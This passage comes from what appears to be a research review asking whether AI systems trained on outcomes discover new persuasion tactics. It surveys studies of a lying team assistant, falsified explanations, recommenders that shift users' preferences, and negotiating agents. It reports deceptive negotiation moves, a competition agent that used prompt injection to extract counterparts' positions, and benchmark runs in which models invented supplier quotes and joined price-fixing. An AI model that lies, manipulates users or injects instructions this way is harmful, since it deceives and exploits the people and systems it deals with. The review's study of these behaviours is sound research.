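To plan its lies, it needed a model of how trust changes, and the researchers compared two. One came from earlier research on trust in robots. It counts the assistant's successes and failures and gives an average level of trust, before adjusting for trust in the other players, of

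(1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures)

where a and b measure how strongly the person reacts to each. With both set to 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones has a trust level of 0.67, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 0.62. The other model was a neural network that learned from the players' actual allocations, without a theory of trust.

The network predicted the allocations better than the theory-based attacker did and lowered team scores more (p < 0.05). Scores fell significantly below those of the honest rounds in the 13 teams that faced the network, but not in the 12 teams that faced the theory-based attacker (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the simple theory leaves out biases in how people assign trust.

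That may be right, but the two attackers differed in other ways. The theory-based one planned to the end of the game, while the other looked only five rounds ahead. The theory-based one also had an extra reward term that penalised the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The study was also small. A comparison with an assistant that told the same number of lies at random moments would show how much the timing mattered.

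Existing categories cover most of this strategy. A wrong answer is false information, and agreeing with the team's best player relies on that player's credibility. People supplied both of these tactics, and the program supplied the timing. The timing is much harder to code, because a lie in any single round looks like an honest mistake. A coder would need to see the whole game, and even then might notice only that the assistant had become less reliable. The players noticed this and gave the assistant fewer points as its failures mounted, but by then it had already done most of its damage.

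Musaffar and colleagues also gave several language models records of the games and asked them to divide the points. The attack lowered every model's score, so this strategy doesn't depend on anything unique to people. Scores fell most for the two models that reason at length before answering, but those models had scored highest in the honest rounds, so their scores had the most room to fall.

Another experiment also found no advantage from using psychological theory. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), chatbots simply told to manipulate people steered them towards harmful options about as often as chatbots given established psychological strategies.

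### Explanations optimised to mislead

Many AI systems that advise people also explain their recommendations, often with scores that show how much each piece of information contributed. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether a third party could steer people by changing only these scores.

They used four tasks: judging whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic. For each task, they first recorded how 42 to 80 people responded to different recommendations and explanations, then fitted a small neural network to predict their decisions. The networks predicted 65 to 79 per cent of decisions correctly.

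They then started from random scores and adjusted them step by step, each time making the network more likely to predict the decision they wanted. The scores still had to add up to support the system's actual recommendation, so that the display would not contradict itself, but they did not otherwise have to reflect how the system had reached that recommendation.

In one version, Li and Yin chose target decisions that would treat groups unequally, such as "high income" for men and "low income" for women. New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw explanations from standard methods in three of the four tasks, on at least one of two measures of error. In the fourth task, toxicity, the difference was only marginally significant. In another version, the targets were the decisions most likely to be correct, and the altered explanations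 made people more accurate in every task except toxicity, where they were already doing well.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. The ratings support that, but Li and Yin did not run the stricter test of warning participants that an explanation might be false and asking them to pick it out.

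Anyone who knew how Li and Yin made these explanations would agree that they are "false information." But the label applies both to the version that made people less fair and to the version that made them more accurate, so researchers can't use it to predict even the direction of the effect. The versions differ in their pattern of scores, which might exploit something as ordinary as attention to the largest number on the screen, or a combination of cues that nobody has described. Researchers would have to simplify the patterns one feature at a time to find out. The channel is fairly new, but we don't yet know whether the susceptibility is also new.

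### Image changes that look like noise

The strongest candidates for a previously unexploited susceptibility come from research on vision. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version to make neural networks more likely to call it a cat, and the other to make them more likely to call it a truck. People could look for as long as they liked before saying which version looked more like a cat.

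The smallest alterations changed each colour value by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. People shown these chose the picture that the networks favoured about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network that was not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. The effect on people is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger alterations. People still see an omelette in the altered picture, and would probably take any changes they notice for noise.

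The findings pass a removal test that most persuasion studies don't include. In another experiment, the researchers compared an altered picture with a version that had the same alteration added in mirror image. Both pictures were changed by the same amount, but the mirrored alteration didn't line up with the image. People still favoured the aligned version, so the effect depends on how the alteration fits the image. The researchers think that people and neural networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Alterations from two quite different network designs worked on people, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of one network.

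Other researchers have reported much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) designed small image alterations using networks trained to withstand them. The altered images strongly disrupted people's choices among nine categories.

However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks on such images, and that agreement fell nearly to chance after controlling for details such as which answers people could choose from. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. This objection is serious for some earlier experiments but less so for the omelette comparison, because both pictures there show the same thing and people favour a different one when asked about a truck.

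A persuasion researcher might classify these alterations as "priming", Zeng and colleagues' category for small cues that activate thoughts, often unconsciously. But a coder looking at the two omelettes would see nothing to label, and the category doesn't specify which pixels to change. No person could design the alterations by hand, although anyone could post the finished picture.

So far the effect is limited to people's judgments of what a picture resembles, which are very different from decisions about what to believe or buy. The researchers suggest that similar alterations might make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

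## Recommender systems that change their users' preferences

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or articles a person sees, and its reward is engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Unlike the button program, it usually has no particular choice to bring about. But what people see can change what they like, and some of those changes lead to more engagement later. The system might therefore learn to shift people's preferences even though nobody gave it a preference to promote.

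### An example with two sessions

Suppose a news app recommends ten articles in each of two sessions. At first, a reader clicks on 50 per cent of cookery articles and 30 per cent of political ones. A session of cookery articles leaves these rates unchanged, but a session of political articles makes the reader more interested in politics, and they then click on 80 per cent of political articles.

| First session | Second session | Expected clicks |
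|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Politics | Politics | 3 + 8 = 11 |

If the app's reward depends only on the next click, it will learn to start with cookery. If the reward is the total over both sessions, it will learn to start with politics, which gets two fewer clicks in the first session but three more in the second. Engineers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Starting with politics then earns more reward if 3 + 8γ is more than 5 + 5γ, which is true when γ is above two-thirds.

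An app can also gain when a reader becomes easier to predict. Suppose a reader wants cricket on half of all days and tennis on the other half, and the app can't tell which day is which. If the reader loses interest in tennis, the app can recommend the right sport every day, though the reader may enjoy sport no more than before.

A next-click system can still change its users' preferences. If the first reader had started by clicking on 55 per cent of political articles, either app would have shown politics and the reader's interest would have grown. But the next-click app would not have chosen politics in order to increase that interest.

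### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether engineers can rely on short-sighted rewards to stop recommender systems from changing their users' preferences. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Rewarding a system only for the next click is supposed to keep its incentive to change users hidden.

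In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions, "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting always earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only its immediate reward should defect, and a basic learning algorithm almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners often cooperated, although each learned only from its immediate reward. One reason is that learners that had cooperated earlier were ahead when the group was compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

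Even without this selection, Q-learning set to ignore future rewards still ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so it tended to cooperate just as it received the benefits of having cooperated the step before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with several types of user. Whenever the service showed one type of user a topic at the top of the page, that type became more interested in it. Users who disliked the top article came back less often. The system could therefore predict clicks better by changing users' interests or by driving some users away. Selection among learners made predictions improve faster, but it also made interests drift further and the mix of users change sooner. In a typical run, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

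A change in the training method increased the drift while the score stayed the same. This is more informative than the presence of drift, which the researchers built into the simulation. For a given level of accuracy, selection led to more drift only among learners that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the drift.

### Polarising simulated readers

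*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a more elaborate strategy, "user tampering". Under the paper's definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

Their system made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they describe it as greatly simplified.

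The trained system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which helped it identify their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then showed them left-wing posts for the second half, when they had come to like those posts much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the system could not polarise, mostly got centrist posts.

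The system found this three-part sequence on its own, but the researchers supplied the susceptibility it exploited. Political fundraisers have long used a similar tactic, sending supporters the other side's most infuriating remarks, so the main novelty is the schedule.

Repeated training kept leading to the polarising strategy, even though a much less manipulative one earned nearly as much reward. The alternative was a simple rule that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. Its random phase would have polarised users a little by accident, so the comparison is imperfect.

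### Predicting preference changes

Ideally, engineers would detect such a strategy before it reached real users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a neural network on records of what people were offered and what they chose. The network estimates how each person's preferences are changing, and engineers can use it to simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

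To judge these changes in preferences, Carroll and colleagues estimate how much engagement the same recommendations would have received from people who had kept their initial preferences, and from people whose preferences had developed under random recommendations. Adding these two quantities to the reward penalises a system for gaining engagement from preferences that it created.

| Recommender | Engagement | With initial preferences | With preferences formed under random recommendations |
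|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but with items its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by almost a third. The next-click system shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon system, but by less.

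These users were simulated too. They chose less randomly when their preferences lay in certain regions, so a system gained by moving their preferences there. Their preferences changed according to an economic model in which people come to like what they expect to be offered. Carroll and colleagues deliberately picked a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The neural network also overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon system's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, although its estimates still placed that system below the penalised one.

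All three simulations are built so that recommendations can change people and the changed people are worth more to the system. These conditions may not both hold for real people.

### Experiments with real users

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

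The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. The ranked political tweets also made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and people wanted to see them less than the chronological ones. People rated individual tweets on the spot, so these results don't show a lasting change in anyone's attitudes.

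Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked for lasting changes in users' political attitudes. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

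Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people who used the algorithm started following conservative activists, and people generally keep following such accounts after returning to a chronological feed. This could also help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

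Other researchers have designed their own rankings. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile or antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

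*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment and found a smaller effect. It tested five ways of ranking posts on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. One added news from credible sources, and another moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Together, the five reduced an index of hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.03 standard deviations.

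### Changing attitudes and learning to change them

These experiments are good evidence that the selection and order of posts can change attitudes, but they don't show that any system learned to change them. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. chose their rankings in advance, so those rankings didn't come from rewarding a system for changing people. Gauthier et al. tested X's own algorithm, but comparing it with a chronological feed can't show why it promoted the posts it did.

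A recommender system would learn to polarise its users only if polarised users brought it more reward. The evidence that they do is weak. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, whether they moved hostile posts up or down the feed. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than moderate political posts. In the larger experiment, the five rankings that reduced hostility were associated with slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. A large and consistent gain from hostility would probably have produced a clearer pattern, although these experiments might miss a gain that took years to build up.

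The system's time horizon also matters. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. That is fairly close to a next-click reward, so angry tweets could rise in the ranking because people respond to them immediately, without the system benefiting from making people angrier in future. But long-horizon training is becoming more common, and Carroll and colleagues cite work on it at YouTube and Meta.

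A direct test would randomly assign users to two recommenders that differed only in how far into the future their rewards were counted. If the long-horizon system kept recommending items that people were unlikely to click on, and those items changed people's preferences in ways that made later recommendations more successful, it would be doing what the simulated systems did.

### What could a persuasion taxonomy label?

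Most items in a feed have a human author, and coders could label many of them with an ordinary taxonomy. An angry post about immigration is a negative emotion appeal, and a post full of crime figures is evidence-based persuasion. Coverage and agreement might both be high, but the labels would not record the order of the posts. If someone took the 30 posts that the polarising system showed to a left-wing user and moved all the right-wing ones to the end, every label would stay the same. The user might end up just as polarised, but the system would gain nothing, because no left-wing posts would be left to click on.

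We therefore need to classify the whole sequence of recommendations, including what the system leaves out. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic feeds. Someone labelling the algorithmic feed post by post could not detect this difference.

Repetition is one familiar category that applies to sequences. Krueger and colleagues partly based their news simulation on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a false story more believable after seeing it before. By that effect, showing a left-wing reader one right-wing post after another should make right-wing claims more credible, but in the polarisation simulation it pushes the reader further left. The label "repetition" fits both cases, so we can't use it to predict which way the reader will move.

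Social proof is a plausible explanation because people can see how popular a post is. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding like counts while keeping the posts in the same order. If the feed favoured conservative posts over equally popular liberal ones, social proof would not explain why, even if hiding the counts reduced the feed's effect.

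Priming may account for some short-lived effects. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Their warmer feelings towards the other party lasted until that survey, which priming explains less well. It fits even less well for the X users who began following new accounts, since each new account changed what they would see for weeks.

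The best fit is probably agenda-setting, a term from media research for the effect of coverage on how important people think an issue is. After switching to the algorithm, people in the study by Gauthier and colleagues gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. But they also changed their opinions of Zelensky and of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, which agenda-setting doesn't cover. Agenda-setting also usually involves an editor who chooses the same front page for everyone, whereas a feed is different for each person and changes when that person follows someone new.

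Researchers have also proposed categories specifically for feeds. Milli and colleagues discuss the idea that ranking exploits people's bias towards "PRIME" content, which is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional. Their findings support the emotional part, but the in-group part is less convincing for politics. A timeline built from the tweets that users said they wanted contained fewer tweets from the other side than Twitter's ranking did, so people may prefer their own side deliberately.

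### Can a side effect be a strategy?

A newspaper that prints crime stories because they sell may leave its readers afraid of burglars, but we wouldn't normally say that it has a strategy of frightening them. Similarly, one could argue that when a recommender system optimized for clicks changes people's opinions, the change is a side effect, and that looking for a persuasion strategy behind it is a mistake.

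This seems right about some cases. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found X's algorithm favouring posts that conflict with users' values. The study covered 715 American users, according to *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026). The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm counts the replies as engagement. If so, users' annoyance helps explain why these posts rank highly, but any lasting change in users' opinions may not affect the ranking.

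However, a reward can favour an effect that nobody intends. None of the learners in the cooperation test took future rewards into account, yet selection kept the ones that behaved as if they did. Companies also select among rankings when they test different versions on different users and keep the versions that bring people back. If one version succeeds by changing what people like, the company may adopt it without finding out why it succeeded. Some definitions of manipulation don't require intent, for similar reasons.

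Selection can also act on the people who post. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" in which people learn what kinds of message spread, gradually changing what everyone can see. In that case, people may discover the tactics while the ranking determines which ones persist. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users would miss most of this effect, because it barely changes posters' incentives.

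A reasonable test is whether the change in people's preferences increases the reward, and whether training or selection favoured the recommendations for that reason. The right-wing posts shown to simulated left-wing users meet this test, since they brought the system little other reward. The conservative shift on X has not met it, because nobody has shown that the shift itself made people use X more. The shift could instead reflect which accounts were posting popular material in 2023, or the preferences of the platform's owner.

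## Negotiating agents and the tactics they use

Negotiation suits outcome-only reward because a program can easily score a price or a division of goods. A negotiating agent usually has to win agreement in words, so persuasion taxonomies have a better chance of describing what it learns than they had with the button program and the recommender systems, which influenced people without writing anything.

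### Feigned interest in a worthless item

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 typed dialogues in which two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, totalling 10 for the whole set. If the two failed to agree, both scored nothing.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then had it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself and reinforced the messages that led to higher scores. After every four updates, they added a round of imitation to keep the agent's language humanlike. The strongest version also planned ahead. Before each turn, it drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

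Against people, this agent averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, while the agent trained only on imitation averaged 4.7 to their 5.8. The first agent got much better deals, but people agreed to a deal with it only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the imitator. Overall, it earned no more than the imitator and mainly left the other side with less.

Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their agents first showed interest in an item that was worthless to them and later conceded it. In one negotiation, the items had these values:

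| Items | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 | 1 |
| 2 hats | 5 | 2 |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 |

The agent offered the ball and asked for everything else, which would have given it 10 points and the person 2. The person refused. The agent then asked for only the hats, also giving up the four books, which were worth no points to it. It still got 10 points, but the person now got 6 and accepted.

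The false opening may have helped the agent. If the agent had begun by asking for the hats, the person might have insisted on one of them, leaving the agent with 5 points and the person with 8. But the person might have accepted 6 points straight away. To find out, researchers would have to replace the opening with an honest one and compare the results across many negotiations.

Lewis and colleagues say that their agents learned to deceive, and note that deceit requires a guess about what the other side believes. But the planning procedure favours any message that tends to precede a high score, so the agents could ask for nearly everything without representing anyone's beliefs.

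### Was the tactic new?

Human negotiators already knew the tactic that the agent discovered. Negotiation textbooks describe a ploy called the "bogey", in which a negotiator pretends that an unimportant issue matters and later trades it for a concession on one that does. Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale studied a close variant in *A Nasty but Effective Negotiation Strategy* (1997), in which both sides want the same outcome on an issue, but one side hides this and "gives way" in return for something else. *Dark Side of Negotiations* (2014), a set of training slides for purchasing staff from the Virginia Department of General Services, lists similar tricks, such as bluffing and exaggerated assertions, among common ploys.

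The agent seems to have found the tactic partly on its own. Nobody programmed it, and Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest, so imitation alone was unlikely to produce deceptive messages. But the agent learned its sentences from people, some of whom probably opened with inflated demands. In the example above, the person said the ball was worth nothing to them, when it was worth 2 points.

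A tactic can fit an existing category and still be hard to identify. Someone reading only the transcript could not tell that the agent was feigning interest in books, because a negotiator who valued them could sincerely open the same way. Coders need to know the agent's private values, which researchers know in an experiment but rarely elsewhere.

The category also doesn't explain why the person accepts. They may be returning a concession, as in Cialdini's principle of reciprocity, or 6 points may simply look good after an offer of 2. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a different negotiator make the opening demand, so that the person would have the same comparison but would owe nobody a concession.

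### Tactics that work on the practice partner

Some of the agent's other habits are less familiar. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues treat this as a language error, but suggest the agent might have learned it because messages that began this way usually came at the end of the human dialogues, and partners seldom replied with further bargaining. A simulated partner trained to imitate those dialogues would therefore tend to stop bargaining too. Real people found the habit frustrating. The agent also tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

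Saying "Deal" before making a counter-offer is arguably the more novel discovery, since it seems to exploit a weakness that the simulated receiver had and people mostly lacked.

Nine years later, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *IB-RL*, using the same task and much larger language models. They trained some agents against a frozen partner and others against a partner that was learning at the same time from its own reward. They then tested each agent on different partners. Each cell in the table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, followed by the agent's average share of its maximum points in those deals.

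| Trained against | Its training partner | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 90%, 76% | 79%, 36% | 60%, 32% | 56%, 60% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86%, 61% | 88%, 59% | Its training partner | 46%, 66% |
| A learning partner | 97%, 56% | 95%, 59% | 98%, 58% | 72%, 70% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents trained against a frozen partner learn to exploit regularities specific to that partner. The top row supports this well, since the agent took three-quarters of its possible points from the partner it had practised on but only about a third from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen-3.5-9B may be a weak negotiator, but that can't fully explain the gap, because another agent of the same size took 59 per cent from GLM-5.2.

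The evidence of specialisation is weaker for the agent trained against DeepSeek. It did just as well against GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, as against its training partner. Its poor results against a copy of itself may only reflect that two stubborn bargainers often fail to agree. Training agents together did not remove specialisation, since the agent in the bottom row reached deals far more often with the partner it trained with than with a copy of itself.

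Wang and colleagues measured deals and points but did not classify tactics, so these figures don't show which regularities the agents exploited. The result resembles the one from the button task, where each adversary's strategy lost most of its effect when used on a different chooser, but in that study the researchers also examined what the adversaries were doing.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents to phone simulated car buyers and ask permission to add them on the messaging service WeChat. After learning to imitate real sales calls, the larger agent persuaded 63 per cent of test customers at least once in three calls. After further training with a simulated customer that was also learning, it persuaded 90 per cent, and the share of its claims that didn't match the customer's records rose from 2.5 to 8.5 per cent. The label "false information" covers those claims, although nobody tested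 whether they helped to persuade customers.

In another version, the seller and the customer shared a reward. They settled into patterns that raised their score, but the seller then won over only 38 per cent of test customers. Both sides gained from the patterns, so it is doubtful that either was persuading the other. A coder who labelled the seller's messages might miss this.

### Learning to start low

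Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from another model. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. When they agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer a reward of 15/20, or 0.75. The buyer gets 0 for walking away and loses a full point for offering more than the budget.

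Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. Within about a dozen rounds of training, it learned to open much lower. For the next eight or so rounds, it opened so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to make concessions and to support its offers with more persuasive language, and its rewards rose again. By the end, it got better prices than models more than ten times its size.

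Liu and colleagues describe the low opening offers as anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later ones towards it. Psychologists have studied anchoring since the 1970s, and the Virginia slides list "an overly high or low figure" as a ploy. In a follow-up, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller learned two tactics that would be familiar to an estate agent. It also anchored, and it probed several buyers to find out which would pay most.

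These tactics may look familiar partly because of how Liu and colleagues set up the training. If the seller made an offer below its own cost, the software intercepted it so that the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistake. This is sensible for training a useful negotiator, but it removes one place where a tactic that works only on AI might have appeared. The five measures they tracked during training also favour familiar tactics. They include the size of the first offer but not how the buyer argues for it.

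*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 existing models without training any. Each model bargained over a price in 1,800 episodes with a simulated counterpart that followed rules the researchers had written. The counterpart had a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance ranging from conciliatory to aggressive. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much of the gain they captured.

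Because the researchers know the counterpart's hidden information, they can reveal it to a model and measure how much its results improve. This helps distinguish a model that misjudges its counterpart from one that judges correctly but bargains badly. The scores cover gains, agreement, beliefs about the counterpart and rule-following, but not tactics. The test would also be poorly suited to finding an unknown susceptibility, since the counterpart sets its prices by rules the researchers already understand.

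### Warmth, dominance and hidden instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote strategies into the instructions for negotiating agents, all based on the same language model. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

Another language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, two traits from research on human negotiators. Warm agents reached more deals. In the chair negotiation, the fitted model predicts a deal in about 55 per cent of negotiations at a warmth score of 0 and 73 per cent at 100. In the multi-issue tenancy and job negotiations, warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted only completed deals, warm agents earned slightly fewer points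 and dominant agents slightly more.

Human theory therefore predicts something about negotiations between AI agents, as one might expect when both sides learned from human writing. But it predicts little about any single negotiation, since warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in points. They might explain more of an agent's average results, because each negotiation also depends on the counterpart. It is also unclear whether warmth itself caused the extra deals. The full text of one set of instructions that scored 0 for warmth was "Be the worst negotiator possible", which would hurt the agent's results for other reasons. A better test would add or remove friendly passages without changing the other instructions.

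The agent that claimed the most value for itself combined prompt injection with a question popularized by the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. Prompt injection hides instructions in a message so that the model reading it follows them as if they came from its own operator. The agent used it to get counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions. It then asked Voss's question, "How am I supposed to do that?", which gently pressures the other side to improve an offer, to push for terms at least as good as those it had learned about.

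This agent ranked in the 4th percentile for its counterparts' satisfaction, so it did not win overall. The best all-round agent prepared at length before negotiating and guarded its plans against other agents. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterparts' satisfaction.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that established negotiation theory cannot account for prompt injection, and this seems right. Models do not reliably separate text they should obey from text they should only read, so a model may follow an instruction even when it plainly arrived in the other side's message. Prompt injection resembles "authority impersonation" in Wei and colleagues' list, and could be compared to a fraudster emailing an employee in the chief executive's name. But that fraud works only if the employee is fooled about who sent the email. If a model obeys without being fooled in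 this way, "authority" is the wrong label for the cause. Researchers could test this by training a model to ignore instructions from counterparts, then checking whether ordinary appeals to authority still work on it.

This is good evidence that a tactic can fall outside human negotiation theory, but it doesn't show that an AI system can discover one, because a person wrote the instructions. That person also worked for a company that sells AI negotiation. The competition had no separate tests of the hidden instructions and the question, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

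### Invented quotes

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, which includes haggling with suppliers by email. The model's score is its final bank balance, and nobody tells it which tactics to use. The benchmark does not train the model, so any tactics come from its earlier training or from reasoning during the run.

In July 2026, the company reported on Claude Opus 5. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined price-fixing schemes with rival machines and broke 11 truces across all its runs. Miranda's (2026) *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* likewise describes lies to suppliers and betrayals of other AI systems.

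Andon Labs (September 2026) gives more detail on newer models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also invented quotes.

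Buyers have long bluffed about rival offers, and these examples fit "false information" equally well. Scaling every price by nearly the same factor helps keep a false price list believable, but a human buyer could do that with a spreadsheet.

Andon Labs labels a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule avoids the problem with feigned interest, which coders can't identify without information that the transcript leaves out. Outside a test, though, a supplier would see only the email and so couldn't apply the rule.

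Knowing whether a model lied does little to predict how well it will do. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made the most money, $15,515 on average. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428, while Opus 5.5 lied and made $9,235. The models differ in many other ways, so lying may still have raised the profits of the models that lied. Researchers could measure its effect by rerunning the same negotiations with plain requests for the same price in place of the false quotes.

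### Did anyone look for unlisted tactics?

Most of this research could have missed an unfamiliar tactic. Andon Labs searched the models' reasoning, notes and emails for misconduct, such as lying, collusion and refused refunds, so an honest tactic that no list includes would not have stood out. Lewis and colleagues read their agents' dialogues and picked out striking behaviour, but they did not count the cases or search systematically for patterns.

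Vaccaro and colleagues had the most material, with more than 120,000 transcripts. They searched these with software that detects a fixed set of features, including gratitude, hedging and direct questions. This method can show that dominant agents ask more direct questions, but it can't detect behaviour outside that set. For future work, the researchers suggest topic modelling, which groups texts without a prior list of topics.

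Wang and colleagues came closer to searching without a list of tactics when they compared the meaning of their simulated car buyers' messages at different stages of training. They used numerical representations like those in the study by Argyle and colleagues. Early and late messages had a similarity of about 0.74, while late messages had a similarity of about 0.86 to one another. The customer's language had therefore changed and then stabilized, but someone would still have to read the messages to find out what had changed. The comparison also left out the messages of the seller, who was the one trying to persuade.

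## Language models optimised to persuade

A negotiating agent is rewarded for the price or share of goods it gets, and persuading the other side is only one way to get it. Other researchers have optimised language models directly for how much they change a person's opinion or another model's stated belief. They have also examined the models' writing more closely, mostly by counting factual claims or checking for strategies on a list.

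### Picking the most persuasive reply

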